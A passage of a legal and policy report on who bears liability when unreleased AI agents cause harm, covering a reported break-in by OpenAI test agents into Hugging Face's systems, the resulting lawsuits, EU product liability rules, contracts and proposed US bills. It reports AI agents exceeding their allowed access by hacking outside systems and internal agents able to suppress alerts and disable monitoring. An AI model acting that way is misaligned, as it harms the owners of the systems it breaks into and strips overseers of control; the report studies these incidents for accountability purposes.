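When the developer itself runs the agent, no partner shares liability, although a testing contractor might. Product liability probably doesn't apply to a model that the developer has never supplied to anyone, which leaves negligence and computer-intrusion law.

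The Hugging Face break-in shows how these would work. There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was careless. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Causation is also easier to prove than usual, since OpenAI has accepted that its models were responsible and found that its standard ChatGPT set-up made such behaviour far less likely. But much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing credentials, and OpenAI could argue that negligence law doesn't cover purely financial losses.

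California's computer-crime law covers these costs better because it lets the owner of a computer system recover losses from an intrusion, including the cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything. However, the owner must show that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the law requires knowledge rather than malice, so his statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable.

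OpenAI knew before the attack that something was wrong in its test environment, because it had just rebuilt a compromised internal service that agents had misused. That doesn't show that it knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and it linked the breach to its models only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of knowledge, if a court accepts it. According to the complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny, one agent described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their employer. No court is known to have extended that rule to AI agents, and doing so would make the developer liable for break-ins that no person at the company knew about.

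A developer would find it harder to claim ignorance after another break-in. According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But awareness of a general risk may show only recklessness, which falls short of the knowledge that California's law requires.

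Businesses harmed by carelessness can therefore be left without a claim, because computer-intrusion law covers their losses only if the defendant acted intentionally or knowingly, and negligence law often excludes those losses.

### The lawsuits so far

None of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into is known to have sued. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for all of the agents' execution records and $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. The $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. A customer of the cloud company Modal Labs could also bring a claim, since Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into that customer's systems too.

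Others have sued instead. The table includes Florida's case for comparison, though it began before the Hugging Face break-in and concerns a public product.

| Claimant | Defendants | Main legal basis | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida**, June 1, 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Damages, penalties, surrender of profits and a court order |
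| **Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)**, September 29 | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on California's computer-crime law | Court orders and legal fees |
| **Public Citizen and three other non-profits**, November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court orders |
| **California**, November 16 | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Court orders, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |

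LASST is a legal non-profit whose own computers were not hacked, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. This argument has some chance, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue after it diverted staff time in a similar way.

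LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead with the lawsuit because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting. He cited "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, which Bot Mutiny's report doesn't specify. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST might achieve less than it hopes even if it wins. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's systems, whether directly or through agents. If OpenAI doesn't know what its agents are doing, another break-in might not violate that order.

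California's public nuisance claim depends less on what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face. The state argues that inadequate safeguards in OpenAI's testing endanger the public as a whole. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control once, the penalty would be about $200,000. It could be much larger if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI misled. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

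No ruling is known in any of the three Californian cases as of early December. The cases also do not seek damages for Hugging Face, so even a final judgment might not settle what a developer owes a company that its agents attack.

### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person in Europe will soon have a stronger claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service from December 9, 2026. If European partners had Mythos 5.2 before that date, claims about it may fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

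Under the preamble to the EU directive, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. Supplying a model only to partners therefore doesn't exempt its provider from liability.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If the hospital were in Dublin, the disabled patient could claim but the hospital couldn't. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed either. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves, even for individuals.

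The patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claim is well suited to harm from an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. It is poorly suited to deliberate misuse, because a model that helps a vetted engineer write an exploit is doing what it was sold to do. If the patient did prove a defect, however, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the engineer.

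The directive makes such claims easier to prove in ways that matter for a model outsiders can't test:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A violation of the EU AI Act might count, although no court has decided whether its duties for models are product safety rules.
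- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can challenge each of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

### The directive's own market test

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. The definition of market placement closely matches the one in the EU AI Act, so supplying one partner in Ireland counts as placing the product on the market. If the developer supplied only American partners and one partner's agent attacked the Dublin hospital, the developer could probably use this exemption.

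The directive covers internal use more easily than the AI Act does. It defines putting into service as the first commercial use in the Union of a product that has not already been placed on the market. It also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A developer whose Dublin staff used an unreleased agent in their daily work could therefore be liable to a patient whom the agent harmed. The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's exception for purely internal processes.

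The claim still depends on where the developer uses the agent. If staff in San Francisco ran the agent and it broke into the Dublin hospital over the internet, the harm would occur in the Union, but the agent would arguably have been used outside it. The patient would then need another claim, such as negligence.

European businesses must also rely on their national laws, which usually require proof of fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal hurt businesses most, since the new product rules gave individuals similar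 help with evidence.

### How contracts move the losses

The contract between a developer and its partner determines how they share a loss between themselves. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A cap limits what one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Usage terms set out what the partner may do with the model, and breaking them can trigger the indemnity.

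Suppose the hospital and its patient win $30 million, and the court holds the bank and the developer each responsible for the full amount. The bank pays the developer $4 million a year for the model. Their contract caps the developer's liability to the bank at one year's fees and makes the bank cover any claims that result from forbidden uses.

If the bank had breached the contract by letting the agent access outside systems, it would bear the whole $30 million, even if the victims collected it from the developer first. If the bank had followed the terms and the model was at fault, the bank might still bear most of the loss, because the victims might collect everything from the bank, which could then recover at most $4 million from the developer. The cap therefore weakens the developer's incentive to make the model safer, at least as long as victims can collect from its partners.

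The hospital and the patient never signed this contract, so it doesn't limit what they can claim. They can pursue whichever company is better able to pay. The EU directive also forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability towards an injured person. Even between the two companies, California law doesn't enforce terms that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm.

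Developers' negotiated contracts with their largest partners are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell who has agreed to cover which losses. When a developer uses a model internally, it has no partner to pass losses to, which should give it a strong financial reason to supervise its own agents, provided that victims can win their cases.

Winning a lawsuit also helps victims only if the developer can pay. In a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). After a loss of that size, most victims could go unpaid even if they won.

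## What rules have been proposed for unreleased models?

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed starting safety duties before release, repeating risk assessments as a model changes, and giving regulators information they can check. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier AI in the US Congress, would do some of this, but would let developers delay the public report on some partner-only models.

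The debate largely began with *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the April 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues. They warned that a model used inside a company could exploit its access to weights and training systems, and proposed regular reports and outside oversight. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules. Laws often don't make clear whether they cover internal use, assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. They set out options for closing each gap without endorsing any.

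### Starting duties before release

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how a developer uses a model. Duties could begin once the developer relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. A model that writes training code is both a research project and a working tool, and this approach avoids having to classify it as one or the other. However, regulators would depend on the developer's own account of how it uses the model.

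A limit on computation is easier to check and harder to game. Existing laws count the computation used to train a model, but a law could also count the computation a developer uses to run it. Staff could use a new model up to the limit, after which the full duties would apply. However, the amount of computation may not reflect the risk. Summarising millions of documents could exceed the limit, while a few agents with control over training could stay below it. A computation limit is therefore better for deciding which models a regulator should know about than what safeguards they need.

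*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes rules for access by outsiders. AI systems would be sorted into three tiers by capability, autonomy, area of use and purpose, and a high score on any one of these would put a system in the top tier. Only organisations vetted under criteria set by a regulator or standards body could use that tier. These rules would give partner-only deployment common public criteria, but they wouldn't control what developers do with their own models.

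### Models that keep changing

In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even if no single change seemed important. Staff can also turn one assessed model into several variants, or combine it with other agents in ways that produce new behaviour.

A law could require a new assessment after specified events, such as a test that reveals sophisticated deception, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this already. It lists access to more tools and more computation at the time of use as possible reasons to update a Model Report, but the company judges whether the change materially undermines its earlier safety case. A fixed list of changes, such as permission to start training runs, would leave less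 to the company's judgement. But regulators would have to keep updating the list, and developers might train models to pass the tests it relied on.

Continuous oversight would catch gradual changes better. Developers could keep logs of every modification, evaluation and incident for inspectors to examine, and automated tools could monitor the model as it runs. This costs developers more and requires inspectors who can interpret the logs. An agency as small as the EU's AI Office would have difficulty providing them.

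### What developers would disclose

Charnock and colleagues made the most detailed disclosure proposal in 2026. It would cover a partner-only model if the developer's staff also used it. The table summarises what developers would report and how the proposal would protect sensitive details.

| Information | Examples | Risk of disclosure | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Benchmark scores; relation to public models; share of internal computation | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators first; publish later or in summary |
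| **Usage** | Types of task; how long models work without human direction | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism | Publish general descriptions only |
| **Safety measures** | Monitoring; attempts to defeat safeguards; misalignment tests | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade safeguards | Redact details of specific safeguards |
| **Governance** | Banned uses; number of staff with access; response to incidents | Exposes weak internal processes | Use confidential outside reviews |

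Each developer would publish a general report, redacted where needed, and give a fuller version to regulators or to trusted evaluators such as METR. Reports would be due whenever internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. If little had changed, the developer could mostly confirm the previous report. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because system cards usually accompany releases and could omit work unrelated to the released model.

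They suggest starting with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last of these may be the most useful, because it includes a number that an auditor could check and directly concerns whether one model's errors reach the next.

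A developer could still leave things out. SB 53 makes developers publish frameworks that outsiders can later compare with events, and Charnock and colleagues think this leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead. That seems too optimistic, since the developer also controls most of the evidence about those events. Giving outsiders access is a better safeguard. For example, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

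### Registers and audits

Kwon and Casper explain that regulators may have no power to demand details of an internal model's training computation, abilities and uses until they have shown that a law covers it, but they need those details to show that it does. New York's register of developers only partly solves this problem, because it doesn't list models. A register of internal models would fill the gap. It might not require much extra work, since developers would need an inventory of those models anyway for the reports that Charnock and colleagues propose.

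Lawmakers disagree about whether to make outside evaluation mandatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that California and New York removed this requirement from their bills, while Illinois kept it in SB 315.

### Which unreleased models would Congress cover?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a developer releases a system or provides access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful model internally for years without joining the programme or triggering the ban. Giving a partner access probably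 counts as deployment, though a developer could argue that a hosted model never leaves its custody.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover internal models more fully than SB 53. Like SB 53, it counts access by a single outside organisation as deployment. It would also require large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, whereas SB 53 requires this only when the use is extensive, a term it does not define. Large developers would send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. All frontier developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

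The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk management, expressly including internal use, and report at least every six months. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

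The FRONTIER Act is weaker on public information about partner-only models. If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer could send its transparency report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it until the model is deployed without that confidentiality. If the model is only ever deployed to partners confidentially, the report might never be published. SB 53 requires a public report as soon as the first partner has access, but the FRONTIER Act is intended to override SB 53 and similar state laws.

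Politico published another proposal on October 16, 2026, a confidential draft that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The power to block use suggests that the draft covers internal models.

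*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but improves on it in a few areas, including containment failures and automated AI research. Both can cause harm before a model is released. But the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and evaluators would certify themselves without meeting any official standard. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft left out some measures the company wants.

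| Proposal | Partner-only model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Probably covered, including by the ban | Developer arguably has to cooperate, but the ban doesn't apply |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Covered, but the public report can wait if the deployment is confidential for security reasons | Covered by risk summaries, incident reports, outside assessments and emergency orders; no public report |
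| **Anthropic's draft** | Apparently covered | Apparently covered |

Other members of the House have proposed narrower bills. One would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

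### Leaks, research and unclear thresholds

Developers can reasonably worry about giving regulators sensitive information, because hackers could steal it or a public records law could force its release. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in other high-stakes industries already check confidential information without publishing it. That is a good answer for reports to a regulator, but the public may still get a report with little left in it after redaction. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find, and suggest confidential outside reviews as one way to reduce this problem.

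Rules on internal use could also slow useful research. Kwon and Casper respond that developers would only have to apply the precautions they already take for comparable external products. This works for security and record-keeping but less well for refusals and filters, which safety researchers often need to switch off. Reporting would also take staff time and money. Charnock and colleagues expect most of this to go into setting up the process, but they don't estimate the amount.

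Unclear thresholds are harder to fix. Requiring a report every 90 days helps, because the developer must report even if it decides that nothing significant has changed. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days. But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and deployment requires a third party. Giving internal agents control over training might therefore not count, even if it greatly increased the risk.

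### Could stricter rules keep models private?

If the heaviest duties begin at release, developers have a reason to withhold their models. Kwon and Casper warn that companies gain a large advantage from AI that can replace scarce experts, and will organise their work to keep that advantage. The most capable models could then stay inside companies, where regulators know least about them.

Developers also have strong reasons to release models, since a model used only in-house earns no money from customers. No developer is known to have kept a model private to avoid safety rules, and Anthropic and Google gave the risk of misuse as their reason for restricting access. Safety rules could plausibly lead developers to keep models private, but there is little evidence so far that they have affected a release decision.

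Kwon and Casper argue that comparable internal and external models should meet the same safety and security requirements, which would remove much of the incentive to avoid release. One penalty they consider is barring a company from releasing models until it follows the rules on internal use, but this would matter little to a company with no plans to release any.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the largest developers' incentive to keep models unreleased, because their outside assessments would cover both in-house use and use by partners. But a developer could still avoid a public report by keeping a model in-house, or delay one by giving partners access on confidential terms. Developers that want to publish less would therefore have a reason to add security-related confidentiality clauses to their partners' contracts.
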